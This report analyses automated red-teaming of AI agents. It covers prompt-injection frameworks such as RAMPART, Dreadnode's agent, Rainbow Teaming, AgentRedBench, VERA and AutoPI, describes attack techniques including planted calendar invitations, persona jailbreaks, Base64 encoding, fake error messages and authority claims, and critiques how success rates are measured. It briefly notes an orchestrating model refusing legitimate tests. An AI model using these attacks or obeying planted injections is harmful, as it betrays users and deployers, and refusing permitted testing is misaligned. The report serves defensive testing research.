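Microsoft built RAMPART on top of PyRIT for engineers who are still developing an agent. Developers write each adversarial scenario as a test in pytest, a common tool for testing Python code, according to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (May 2026). The tests can then run whenever someone changes the agent, and a failed test can block the change, as it would for any other bug.

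In the calendar case, a developer would write the adapter, choose the user's request and specify the event to look for. RAMPART would plant the invitation, send the request through the adapter and check the outcome after each turn, stopping early if the attack succeeded. Its built-in evaluators can detect a tool call, a phrase in the response or a side effect such as a new event. Microsoft documents one type of attack, indirect injection, which it calls a "cross-prompt injection attack", and says it will add more.

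RAMPART uses "probe" for a check that the agent does something desirable, and the same evaluator can serve in a probe or an attack. Detecting a calendar call would count as a pass in a probe for normal summarising, while detecting a call that creates "Balloon" would count as a failure in an attack test. Probes never plant an injection, so they measure only whether the assistant works normally, not whether it still works under attack. RAMPART lets a team combine evaluators, which could keep an idle assistant from passing an attack test. The framework itself records infrastructure failures as errors, so a crashed connection does not count as a safe result.

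An attack may fail against a model once and succeed the next time, so RAMPART can repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe runs. An introductory example from Microsoft uses three runs and a threshold of 0.8, so all three must be safe, because two out of three is only 67%. An assistant that behaves unsafely in 20% of runs would still pass about half of such tests (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Three runs are therefore too few to tell a fairly safe assistant from a borderline one.

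The 80% standard is also lenient for attacks that an attacker can easily repeat. If attempts were independent, an attack that works one time in five would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten invitations. That might be tolerable if the result were a minor nuisance, but it would be hard to accept for a bank transfer.

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the founder of Microsoft's AI Red Team, described one use of RAMPART in Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*. After a vulnerability was reported, Microsoft's incident response team used RAMPART to generate 100 variants of it and test how well each one worked. Engineers then applied mitigations and ran the variants again. Kumar said this reduced weeks of expert work to hours.

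This guards against fixes that block only the exact wording in the report, which are common. But all 100 variants come from one attack. If they only reworded an imitated software notice, for example, blocking them would reveal little about whether the fix also stops a message that claims a manager's approval. Kumar gave no success rates for the variants, so it is hard to tell how much they differed or how much the mitigations helped.

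### Dreadnode's agent runs the framework itself

To go beyond a default scan or a ready-made test package, a person usually has to choose the attacks, transforms and scorers. The security company Dreadnode uses a language-model agent to make these choices. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a library of more than 45 attacks, 450 transforms and 130 scorers. An operator states a goal in plain language, and the agent writes a Python script, runs it and summarises the results. The operator can then ask for a different attack or another transform without describing the target again.

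Their case study tested Meta's Llama Scout with 68 goals concerning harmful content and bias. The agent used Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation, and two methods in which a model refines prompts along the branches of a tree or graph. It combined these three methods with four transforms (a persona that claims to lift the safety rules, a role-play wrapper, translation and Base64 encoding) and also ran attacks with no transform. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, with a reported success rate of 85%.

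The 85% depends on a generous definition of success. It matches 573 recorded findings out of 674 attacks, but only 401 attacks (59.5%) produced what Dheekonda and colleagues classify as full jailbreaks. Another 20 produced partial compliance and 253 ended in refusal. The breakdown by severity suggests where the difference comes from:

| Score | Attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.9 and above (critical) | 232 |
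| 0.7 to 0.9 (high) | 141 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 (medium) | 48 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 (low) | 152 |

The top three rows add up to 421, the same as the number of full and partial jailbreaks combined. If the two sets of figures describe the same attacks, the 152 low-severity findings must be refusals, and counting them raises the rate from 62% to 85%.

Dheekonda and colleagues report success rates of 100% for Crescendo and for graph search, and 96% for tree search. Three rates that high cannot average 85%, so they probably count something other than attacks, perhaps goals broken at least once. The agent also did not run every combination, since 68 goals, three methods and five transform settings would have made 1,020 attacks. The comparison between transforms may therefore involve different goals. In that comparison, Base64 did slightly worse (75%) than no transform (80%), so adding transforms to a library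 may not make its attacks more effective.

Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out further limits. Llama Scout is a mid-sized open model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current frontier models. The study used a small part of the library, and Dheekonda and colleagues expect a full assessment to take days. Nobody has compared the agent's choices with those of human experts in a controlled test. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 both wrote and judged the attacks, so any error in how it identifies harm could affect both steps.

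Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the orchestrating model sometimes refuses to build a legitimate test because the goal looks harmful. Refusals are most likely on sensitive subjects such as self-harm or weapons, which developers particularly want to test thoroughly. The team chose Kimi for its attacker and judge partly to avoid such refusals. The orchestrator's refusals are easy to miss in a summary of results because an attack that never ran produces no failure to report.

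The case study tested only what Llama Scout wrote, although the library includes attacks on tools and on groups of agents. In a July update, Dreadnode (2026) added a module called ATLAS (separate from MITRE's catalogue of the same name), which attacks deployed environments in eight modes and records the tool calls agents execute in each trial. Those records are closer to what the calendar example requires than the 85% figure is.

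### Should attack libraries be public?

Microsoft's team has acknowledged that PyRIT is useful to attackers as well as defenders. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) notes that PyRIT can automatically jailbreak a model using uncensored versions of powerful models. The team released the tool openly so that other organisations could find weaknesses in their own systems.

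Dheekonda makes a similar case for Dreadnode's agent, arguing that the techniques are already public and that the greater risk is that defenders fail to test their systems before attackers do. Sharing attacks is particularly valuable for injections because, as Microsoft observed when it released RAMPART, an attack on one product often works on another with minor changes. Without a shared library, each company has to find the same weakness on its own.

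But attackers benefit from that transfer too. Dheekonda also concedes that his agent lets people combine and run attacks with less scripting skill. So the argument that the techniques are already public is weaker for a tool that selects and runs them than for a list of them.

Attackers can use openly released security tools, as a recent case from conventional security shows. CyberStrikeAI is a penetration-testing platform that uses AI to break into computer networks with the owner's permission. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought it in late September 2026 and withdrew the open-source version about two months later because attackers were using it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that users had made more than 1,300 forks (copies of the project) before the withdrawal, and that independent copies are still online. The project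 carried a warning to use it only on authorised systems, but Kaspersky found it in a campaign against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America.

CyberStrikeAI is only partly comparable to an injection library, because it attacks networks rather than language-model agents. It also plans and carries out an intrusion, while a library only supplies the wording of prompts. Dreadnode's agent is more similar to CyberStrikeAI, because it also chooses, runs and revises attacks. Developers cannot recall copies of a prompt library or an attack tool after withdrawing it, so they have to weigh misuse before they publish.

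They can also make that decision separately for each part of a framework. Adapters, scorers and taxonomies are of little use to an attacker, while new attack texts that work on current products are much more useful. Dziemian and colleagues made roughly this distinction when they released the IPI Arena scenarios but few of the successful attacks. Their choice makes the results harder for outsiders to reproduce, which is a loss for research. Warning the affected developer before publication hinders research much less. Dheekonda confirmed that his team had not warned Meta before publishing Llama Scout's harmful outputs word for word, including malicious code and instructions for chemical synthesis.

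## How does a catalogue become test cases for a particular agent?

A catalogue entry describes a technique in general terms, so a tester has to fit it to the agent under test. The tester reviews the agent's tools and data sources, chooses a goal those tools make possible, and chooses the source through which the attack will enter. The tester then writes the attack in that source's format and adds a checker to determine whether the attack succeeded.

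Suppose the calendar assistant can read, create, move and delete events, invite people to them and open attached documents. An attacker's five possible goals are to add an event, delete one, move one, invite an outsider to a private meeting, or get a link into the summary. Wiring money is not a possible goal because the assistant has no tool for it. Getting a link into the summary requires only the reading tools, so a tester who considered only tools that change the calendar would miss it. An outsider's text can enter through an invitation's title, its description or an attached document. A title has room for only one short line, while a document can hold a long story about a manager's approval. For the link, the checker inspects the summary, and for the other four goals it inspects the calendar after the run.

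Some frameworks automate the first steps. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, includes a generator that reads the agent's tools and system prompt (its standing instructions), infers which risk categories are relevant and writes cases for each. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* recommends always adding goals and policies specific to the application, such as a shop's rule against refunds outside its policy, even when other cases are generated.

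### Counting the runs

Using the 34 techniques in PIAtlas, a full test of the calendar assistant would take

5 goals × 34 techniques × 3 entry points × 5 repeats = 2,550 runs.

That gives 510 test cases, each run five times. The counts can be multiplied because Damianakis and Psounis leave goal and delivery out of their taxonomy. The total of 510 is a low estimate because it assumes a single user request and one technique per attack. The 34 techniques form 561 pairs, and testing every pair would take 42,075 runs.

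Frameworks reduce the total mainly through their defaults. Promptfoo generates a base set of cases, then adds another set for each strategy and keeps the base cases. Fifty base cases with two strategies would become 150, or 100 if the tester switches off the base cases. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* lists many strategies but recommends just two for most applications, one for single-turn attacks and one for adaptive conversations. The Strands Agents developers advise keeping the number of cases low while adjusting a test, because each case is a whole conversation. The example report in Strands Agents' *Red teaming quickstart* has three cases and two strategies, for a total of six attacks.

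Testers lose no coverage by dropping combinations that cannot work, such as a long story in an event title. Cutting repeat runs of the same test eliminates more runs but makes it easier to miss weaknesses that appear only in some runs, which is also a problem with RAMPART's three-run tests.

### Searching a grid

A plan like this tries only one wording for each combination. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a search that keeps improving the wording, although it was used to find jailbreaks for chatbots. The main version uses a grid of ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, and ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination.

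At each step, the program takes a prompt from a random cell and chooses a different destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, once for the new risk and once for the new style. The target answers the rewritten prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the destination cell. The program keeps the prompt that produced the more harmful answer. A trick that works for fraud can therefore spread to cybercrime. The search performed worse when Samvelyan and colleagues stopped prompts from moving between cells.

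After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, compared with 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Because a full grid can contain many copies of one attack, Samvelyan and colleagues discard rewrites that are too similar to the original, about 24% of the total. Removing this filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised a measure of overlap between prompts from 0.42 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 means identical. The style labels are also uncertain, because they record the style the program requested and no classifier checks whether the prompt has it.

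Later work kept the grid. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) uses the same two axes, and *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes a 10 × 12 version that supplied 800 prompts for training. *T-MAP* (2026) uses an 8 × 8 grid for agents with tools for email, Slack, web browsing, files and code. An attack counts as realised only if the agent completes the harmful task with its tools. The program records which tool calls work one after another and passes that record to the model that rewrites the prompts.

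Against agents running GPT-5-mini, the search found a realised attack for an average of 57.8% of the cells, compared with 32.5% for a search modelled on Rainbow Teaming. Both searches tried 300 prompts in each of five environments. The first found an average of 21.8 distinct successful tool sequences, and the second found 12.8. This count is a useful extra measure because a search could fill many cells by restyling one sequence. The user is the attacker in these tests, so the rates do not measure how the agents would handle a planted invitation.

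### Starting from specific harms

Risk categories are often too broad to test directly. "Leaking sensitive information" could mean leaking a password or the guest list of a private meeting. In *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025), a model first lists specific outcomes that the agent's tools make possible. It then writes test cases for each outcome one at a time. The model sees the earlier cases, and each new case must differ from them in its sequence of tool calls or in the hostile element in the environment. A case contains the user's request, the starting data and the sequence of tool calls the agent would make if the harm occurred.

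Zhou and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of California, Santa Cruz, built 16 test agents from 123 tools. They used four risk categories per agent, six outcomes per category and five cases per outcome, for 1,920 cases in total. They report 2 to 2.5 times the coverage of a baseline in which the model writes 30 cases per category directly. The table shows the average number of distinct tool sequences in those 30 cases.

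| Method | Distinct tool sequences |
|---|---|
| Cases written directly and independently | 15.6 |
| Outcomes first, cases written independently | 18.3 |
| Outcomes first, earlier cases in view | 28.4 |

The full method has 1.8 times the baseline's coverage by this measure, and most of the gain comes from showing the model its earlier cases. The instructions also ask for new tool sequences, so the measure partly tests how well the model follows instructions. These sequences are fairly good predictions of what the agent does. In unsafe runs with GPT-5-mini, the agent carried out the whole predicted sequence 63.5% of the time.

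The figure of 2.5 for distinct outcomes is harder to justify. The main experiment generated six outcomes per category, fewer than the average of 6.68 in the baseline's 30 cases. A further experiment generated up to 15, which would be at most 2.2 times the baseline.

Agents refuse many of these first drafts because the harmful intent is obvious. A second model, the attacker, reads the execution trace of each failed attempt and rewrites the case up to three times, choosing from strategies such as urgency, technical slang and claimed authority. With the large model DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, three independent attempts succeeded on 34.2% of the cases GPT-5-mini had refused. Showing the attacker its earlier attempts raised this to 37.8%, and adding the traces raised it to 45.6%.

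DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so using it for every rewrite takes a lot of compute. Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on R1's successful attempts. They condensed the reasoning into four parts: what the case tests, why earlier attempts failed, which strategies to try and how to apply them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for succeeding, keeping the original harm and following the format. Averaged over five agent settings, training raised the small model's success rate on refused cases from 25% to 51%. R1 reached 45%, or 51% with the same four-part format. The small model wrote about a third as much text as R1 but did worse on agents whose tools were all new to it.

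A rewrite must keep the original outcome, tool sequence and intent, because otherwise the attacker could swap a hard case for an easy one. But the attacker may change the user's request as well as the planted text. In one example about a phishing email, the user in the rewritten request orders the agent to complete every verification step and supply the password. A real phisher could not edit that request, so the attacker's 48.9% success rate on refused cases with a hostile environment probably overstates what an outsider could achieve.

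### Giving the catalogue to the attacker and the judge

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), from the company StackOne, tests only indirect injections. The attacker can change content in 24 simulated workplace services, such as Gmail, Salesforce and Google Calendar, but not the user's request. The catalogue defines five attack types. The attacker and the judge both receive these definitions word for word, so an unclear definition can distort both the attack and the verdict.

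| Attack type | What the injection changes | A calendar version |
|---|---|---|
| URL relay | Adds the attacker's link to the agent's reply | The summary recommends a link to meeting materials |
| Destination hijack | The recipient of an authorised message | A confirmation goes to the attacker |
| Content hijack | The text of an authorised message | A reply to the organiser contains the attacker's code |
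| Tool argument hijack | Extra fields in an authorised change | Moving an event also makes it public |
| Tool family creep | An extra call to a related tool | Summarising the week leads to a new event |

The "Balloon" attack is closest to tool family creep. Attacks of the last two types succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model, because the user's request explicitly ruled out the extra action. The user in the Balloon example sets no such limit. The other three types exploit requests that leave something open, such as asking the agent to answer urgent messages without saying where to send the replies. All 215 scenarios in the main set come from these three types, so the last two do not lower the overall results.

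Each scenario allows up to five attempts, and the attacker reads the judge's explanation after a failure. Partial successes count towards ASR.

| Target models | Scenarios broken within five attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4, mini and nano | 63.7–72.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash Lite | 78.6–81.4% |

Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 generated scenarios and kept the 648 in which an attack had at least partly succeeded against Haiku 4.5. A limit of five per service and attack type left 258, and the test runs timed out after 215 of them. They accept that this selection makes the attack success rates higher than a random sample would give, and say their main claim is the ranking of the models. But the selection also affects the ranking, because it was based on Haiku's known weaknesses and no other model's. Part of Haiku's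 47-point gap from Sonnet, which Dingeto and Leeney attribute to alignment training, may therefore come from the selection.

They also tested whether repeating an attack helps, using 96 scenarios against Haiku. A single attempt succeeded in 55.2% of scenarios, up to three attempts with the same text succeeded in 68.8%, and rewriting the text after each failure succeeded in 77.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from rewriting over repeating the same text runs from −4 to +21 percentage points, so the experiment does not show that rewriting helps. The results do support keeping some repeats in the calendar plan, even if that means testing fewer combinations.

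### Generating the checker as well

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a framework in which each test case consists of a goal, a starting state and a program that checks whether the agent reached the goal. A language model writes these programs, since writing one by hand for every case would limit how far the testing can scale.

VERA's taxonomies, drawn from about 800 papers, contain 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 environments, which make 286,440 possible combinations. For each pair of risk and method, the program samples ten environments and keeps those with the necessary resources and actions. Feng and colleagues then removed duplicates, which left 39,078 goals. They built test cases from these goals and kept 1,600.

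A model creates the starting state by calling the simulated services, for example to add an email containing a password to the inbox. The framework records these calls and replays them exactly before each run. After the run, the checker examines the final state of the services. If the state doesn't show whether the harm occurred, the checker examines the tool calls. It uses the agent's reply only when the reply itself would be the harm, such as by revealing a password.

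A checker written in code always gives the same verdict on the same evidence, so a faulty one repeats its mistakes. The checker also runs only when the attacking model reports success. Feng and colleagues designed it this way to catch false claims of success, but it will miss any harm the attacking model does not report.

They also run a harmless version of each case, and agents completed 70.5% of these tasks on average. A failure may be caused by a faulty starting state or checker, but also by an incapable agent or a crashed service, so the 29.5% failure rate is not an estimate of how many tests are broken.

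The attack results were higher, at 90.6% with a hostile user and 93.9% when the attacker could also alter tool results. Both settings assume a hostile user, so neither rate measures what an outsider could do with only an invitation.

### Invalid, impossible and duplicate cases

Dingeto and Leeney found that some of their generated scenarios used invented tool names or identifiers that clashed with existing data. Twelve scenarios in an earlier version referred to channels or tasks that did not exist. Some agents reported the problem and others made up a substitute, so the verdict depended on how a model handled missing data. Correcting these scenarios changed the success rates by no more than three points.

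A test case whose attack cannot succeed makes an agent look safer than it is. Keeping only the scenarios that worked on Haiku removes such cases, but it also removes valid attacks that Haiku resisted. A tester can instead check each case without a model. A script that adds "Balloon" directly to the calendar should make the checker report a successful attack, and an unchanged calendar should make it report a failed one. If either result is wrong, the checker needs fixing before any agent takes the test. The script also shows that the goal is possible with the available tools.

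When a risk cannot occur in an environment, a test case written for that pair may test something else. Feng and colleagues say that travel services lack the system-level access needed for privilege escalation (gaining permissions one should not have), yet 73.7% of runs for that pair succeeded. The model that wrote the goals may have broadened the category to fit the travel tools. If so, the cases cover less than their risk labels suggest.

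Whether two test cases are duplicates depends on the purpose of the test. Two invitations might both lead the agent to add an event, one with a forged software notice and the other with a claim of authority. Zhou and colleagues would count these as one case because the tool sequence is the same, while PIAtlas would list two techniques. Removing one would make sense when testing the agent's permissions, but not when testing its resistance to persuasion.

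### When one model writes and grades the tests

Several of these projects used one model as both attacker and judge, as Dreadnode did with Kimi K2. Researchers have tested how far their judges' verdicts can be trusted by comparing them with verdicts from people or other models.

| Work | Attacker | Judge | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B during the search, GPT-4 for the main results | People agreed with GPT-4 81% of the time and with each other 83% |
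| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 or the trained 8B model | GPT-4.1 | People agreed on 94 of 100 cases |
| *T-MAP* | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings of 96 runs |
| Dingeto and Leeney | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 agreed on whether harm occurred in 92.1% of 178 attempts |

Haiku's judgments do not seem to have been biased towards its own attacks. In 11 of the 14 cases where Haiku and GPT-5.4 disagreed about whether harm occurred, GPT-5.4 labelled the outcome harmful and Haiku did not. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can make the same mistakes. In the *T-MAP* experiments, DeepSeek's ratings correlated more closely with those of three other models (0.89 to 0.97) than with human ratings. Samvelyan and colleagues found a larger problem in a separate cybersecurity test, where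 the automated judge counted every prompt as a success but human experts accepted only 80% to 94%.

A second judge also cannot correct a badly chosen success criterion if both judges use it. If the criterion for the calendar attack requires an event titled "Balloon", both will miss a successful attack in which the agent adds the event under another title.

Using one model to write all the attacks also limits their variety. Dingeto and Leeney trained a small classifier to detect attacks written by two Claude models. It caught 99.2% of those models' attacks on services not in its training data, but only 85.5% of attacks by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% of those by Gemini 3 Flash. The generated attacks often shared surface features, such as fake audit records. A tester with the budget for a second model should therefore consider having it write some of the attacks as well as check the verdicts.

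## Does working through a catalogue find more than searching for whatever succeeds?

A tester limited to 500 runs per scenario can spread them across a whole catalogue or use them to rework whichever attack seems most promising. Most automated attackers rework the promising attack, because their designers judge them by attack success rate. The argument for spreading the runs is that an attacker needs only one technique that works, so an agent's robustness is determined by the technique it handles worst.

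Damianakis and Psounis express this as an inequality in their work on AutoPI, which they designed to cover a whole taxonomy. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which an agent survives a best-effort attacker who may use only class c. If C is the set of all classes and S is the set that a test includes, then

lowest R(c) in S ≥ lowest R(c) in C.

A test that leaves out the weakest class therefore overstates robustness. Suppose the calendar assistant survives in only 45% of scenarios against scenario framing, 70% against structural spoofing, and at least 80% against each of instruction manipulation, obfuscation, social engineering and output coercion. A test without scenario framing would put the worst case at 70% instead of 45%. In practice, none of the four agent benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis examined for PIAtlas had a template for scenario framing.

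Even 45% overstates how often the assistant survives, because a real attacker can change class from one scenario to the next. If structural spoofing breaks 30 scenarios out of 100, scenario framing breaks 55, and 20 of those scenarios are broken by both, the two classes together break 65 and the assistant survives in 35. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a paper on showing agents untrusted text as images, likewise notes that several attackers together can break more than the best one alone.

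Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios at 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, the model withstood it in 36% of the same scenarios. The general attacker could presumably have used turn injection too, so it missed working attacks in at least 24% of the scenarios. This supports testing techniques separately, but it also suggests that each one needs a thorough search.

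### What coverage measures

Technique coverage is the share of a taxonomy's techniques with which at least one attack succeeded against a given target. Damianakis and Psounis also calculate it for classes and sub-techniques. An attacker that succeeds in 500 scenarios with one forged notice has a high attack success rate (ASR) but covers only one technique in 34.

The two measures can disagree sharply. Damianakis and Psounis cite a comparison from ASPIRE, a red-teaming engine by He and colleagues (2026). A search that only exploited what had already worked reached an ASR of 45.5%, while one that only explored reached 40.0%. But the exploring search found 81 unique vulnerabilities and the other found 24. (A vulnerability there is a combination of consequence, method and environment.)

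Coverage is much simpler than the R(c) in the inequality, because one success in 900 scenarios counts as much as 500. It can show that a class works somewhere, but it can't identify the weakest class. That would require attacking all the scenarios separately with each class, as Google did for turn injection. Damianakis and Psounis accept this and call the inequality an illustration, and they recommend reporting results for each class alongside coverage and ASR.

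Cisco has made a similar recommendation for attacks in which the user is the attacker, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. It wants developers to publish an attack success rate (ASR) for each strategy, because models differ widely within each one. In Cisco's own results, a single figure for each model would have obscured large differences between single prompts and longer conversations. Single-prompt attacks succeeded 64.9% of the time against Amazon's Nova Micro and 34.1% against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. In longer conversations the order reversed, with 30.9% for Nova Micro and 88.3% for Grok.

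Coverage also has an advantage over the usual measure of attack variety, which is the distance between texts. An attacker can increase that distance by changing capital letters or adding an irrelevant opening, but these edits don't change the technique, so they don't increase coverage. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes OpenAI's trained attacker, reports strong diversity based on people reading the attacks, so outsiders have no number to compare.

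### How AutoPI works through the taxonomy

AutoPI uses a generator model to write injections against a target model, and a judge model to explain why they failed. Damianakis and Psounis used one open model, Qwen3.6-35B, as both generator and judge throughout. AutoPI attacks one scenario at a time. It receives the user's request and the attacker's goal and, after each attempt, the checker's verdict and a transcript of the agent's tool calls and replies. Damianakis and Psounis call this set-up deliberately permissive.

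AutoPI's search starts with a fixed attack, called the seed. For AgentDojo, the seed is the benchmark's own strongly worded template, which presents the attacker's goal as an authoritative note to deal with before the user's task. If the seed fails, AutoPI makes one attempt for each of 132 sub-techniques, which are the 131 in the PIAtlas taxonomy plus an entry for strings of meaningless characters.

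For each sub-technique, the generator receives the definitions, one example and, when a transcript is available, the document in which the line will appear. It writes one short line that states the goal in that style. The sweep starts with the techniques that Damianakis and Psounis expected to work best, mostly structural spoofing, and obfuscation comes near the end.

If the whole sweep fails, AutoPI refines the failed lines. The judge reads a condensed transcript and picks a failure mode from a fixed list, such as the agent treating the line as data or flagging it as out of place. It adds one factual sentence of explanation but does not propose a fix. The generator then writes a different version with the same sub-technique, while seeing the diagnosis and the earlier failures. Each line gets up to three new versions, so the maximum number of attempts per scenario is

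1 seed + 132 sweep lines + (132 × 3) refinements = 529.

AutoPI normally stops at the first success. In one AgentDojo scenario, the user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the attacker wants the colleague to receive a phishing link. The seventh attempt, which used a fake error message, succeeded.

A tester can rearrange or drop any of these steps. Damianakis and Psounis also ran a version that skips the sweep and rewrites the seed for up to 600 attempts. Because this version doesn't need a taxonomy, it is a useful control for the full search.

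### More techniques, fewer broken scenarios

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other adaptive attackers on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B also serving as the target. The first, from *Climbing the Hill* (2026), was trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust models. The second, PIMiner from *Agent Against Agent* (2026), builds a library of strategies before the test. Each strategy is a file with a template, examples, the tasks and models it suits, and the conditions in which it fails. A router selects the relevant files for each scenario. The third, from *AutoDojo*, uses a language model to improve injections against the target without earlier training.

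| Attacker | Techniques with a success (of 34) | Scenarios broken, all suites | Scenarios broken, without Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed, one attempt | 5 | 10.4% | 24.6% |
| AutoPI, seed and sweep only | 26 | 24.4% | 50.8% |
| AutoPI, full search | 31 | 42.9% | 73.6% |
| AutoPI, seed refinement only | 20 | 68.2% | 86.9% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% | 81.7% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 84.1% | 96.9% |
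| AutoDojo | 21 | not run | 62.2% |

The percentages come from a comparison at roughly equal compute. The technique counts come from longer runs in which the three rival attackers had more than an equal share of compute, so AutoPI had no compute advantage in that comparison.

The full search found the most techniques but broke only about half as many scenarios as *Climbing the Hill*. The two AutoPI strategies are easier to compare with each other because they use the same generator and judge. With 529 attempts each, refining the seed broke 67.0% of scenarios and the full search broke 42.9%. Refinement found all 20 of its techniques within the first hundred attempts, and 99% of its successful rewrites kept at least one technique from the seed. The full search found 24 techniques in its first hundred attempts and seven more after that.

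The full search, which used both strategies, broke 70.6% of scenarios, only about 23 scenarios more than refining the seed alone. So most of the scenarios it broke were also vulnerable to some version of the seed. The extra techniques added variety but exposed few additional scenarios on this target.

This is a problem for the argument from the inequality. Someone who relied on the full search would conclude that Qwen3.6-35B survives in 57% of scenarios, while *Climbing the Hill* shows that it survives in at most 16%. The attacker with narrower coverage therefore gives a much better estimate of the model's robustness. The inequality assumes a best-effort attack within each class, but AutoPI makes at most four attempts with each sub-technique.

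AutoPI's full search is better at finding attacks that the other methods rarely use. It had 16 successes with scenario framing, spread over all four techniques in that class. PIMiner and *Climbing the Hill* had one each, and *AutoDojo* had none. More than 99% of the successes from *Climbing the Hill* contained a claim of authority, and 95% contained an argument that the agent was obliged to comply. No technique appeared in more than 72% of the full search's successes.

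AutoPI still missed three techniques: fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeal. Each succeeded for at least one of the other attackers, so every technique in the taxonomy worked against Qwen3.6-35B at least once. An attacker missing a technique is therefore weak evidence that the model resists it. The attacker may have used the technique poorly or stopped searching before reaching it.

Coverage also doesn't prove that a credited technique caused a success. When a text with five techniques succeeds, all five get credit, although some may have made no difference. This is a bigger problem for the other attackers, whose successful texts usually combine more techniques. The successful sweep lines have a median length of 31 words, compared with 70 for *AutoDojo*, 112 for PIMiner and 219 for *Climbing the Hill*. A tester could learn more about what an authority claim contributes from a short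 line that includes one than from a 219-word message that does.

### What equal compute means

Damianakis and Psounis compared the attackers at equal compute because they use very different amounts per attempt. PIMiner's attacker writes about ten thousand tokens for each attempt, while AutoPI's generator writes one line. To measure compute, Damianakis and Psounis counted all the tokens that the attacker's models and the target generated, then converted these into processor time at 800 tokens per GPU-second.

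| Attacker | GPU-seconds per attempt, without training | Attempts allowed per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 0.6 | 529 |
| Climbing the Hill | 1.8 | 41 |
| AutoDojo | 2.9 | about 100, at roughly three times its share |
| PIMiner | 14.4 | 32 |

The full AutoPI run on AgentDojo generated 147 million tokens, or 51 GPU-hours, which set the limit for the other attackers. *AutoDojo* kept no record of individual attempts, so its result could not be cut back to that limit, and its 62.2% is an upper bound on its success rate within it. Refining the seed used only three quarters of the limit, so its 68.2% may be slightly low.

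The result for *Climbing the Hill* depends heavily on how its training compute is counted. Damianakis and Psounis measured one stage of the training on their own hardware and estimated 78 GPU-hours for all three stages, more than the whole 51-hour allowance. They spread this time over the 99,000 attempts the attacker made on two benchmarks, which adds 2.8 GPU-seconds to each attempt. Counting all of the training against the AgentDojo run would have left no compute for attacks, while counting none would have allowed 100 attempts per scenario and an ASR of 87.4%.

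Spreading the cost is reasonable for a company that will reuse the attacker on many products, but less so for a single test. The estimate is also a lower bound, because the original attacker was trained against paid frontier models at a cost its developers did not report. PIMiner's preparation took only about two GPU-hours, but unlike AutoPI's, it used both the benchmark, AgentDojo, and the target model, Qwen3.6-35B.

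Another reasonable choice is to give attackers an equal number of target runs, as *AutoDojo* does when comparing itself with four earlier attackers. With no defence in place, it broke 52.4% of scenarios, and the best earlier attacker broke 23.1%. Counting runs makes sense when each failed attempt might alert the victim or when the target is expensive to run. AutoPI would also compare less well on this basis. On the first attempt, its seed broke 10.4% of scenarios, compared with 31.9% for PIMiner and 42.6% for *Climbing the Hill*. AutoPI's low cost per attempt helps a tester working offline much more than an attacker who can send only one invitation.

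### Is the coverage result circular?

AutoPI writes attacks from PIAtlas, and its coverage score counts PIAtlas techniques, so a high score could simply show that the generator follows instructions. Damianakis and Psounis ran three checks for this possibility.

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the first successful text from each broken scenario in three separate calls, without knowing which attacker had written it. A technique counted only if at least two calls identified it and quoted the relevant words, so AutoPI got no credit for a technique just because it was trying to use it. The labels included the technique given to the generator in only 78% of the labelled scenarios that the sweep broke, so they did not simply repeat the instructions.

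The model provider's safety filter blocked some calls, which slightly disadvantaged the rival attackers. It removed about 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios on AgentDojo and 5% of those from *Climbing the Hill*. These losses seem too small to explain a lead of nine techniques. Blind labelling removes bias towards a particular attacker but can't correct bias in the taxonomy, since a trick that PIAtlas doesn't list would earn no credit as a new technique.

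An attacker with more successes has more chances to collect techniques, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared samples of 98 successes from each attacker. AutoPI's full search averaged 22.9 techniques, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner, 18.9 for *AutoDojo* and 16.5 for *Climbing the Hill*. AutoPI's lead was 2.5 techniques, down from nine when the samples weren't equal.

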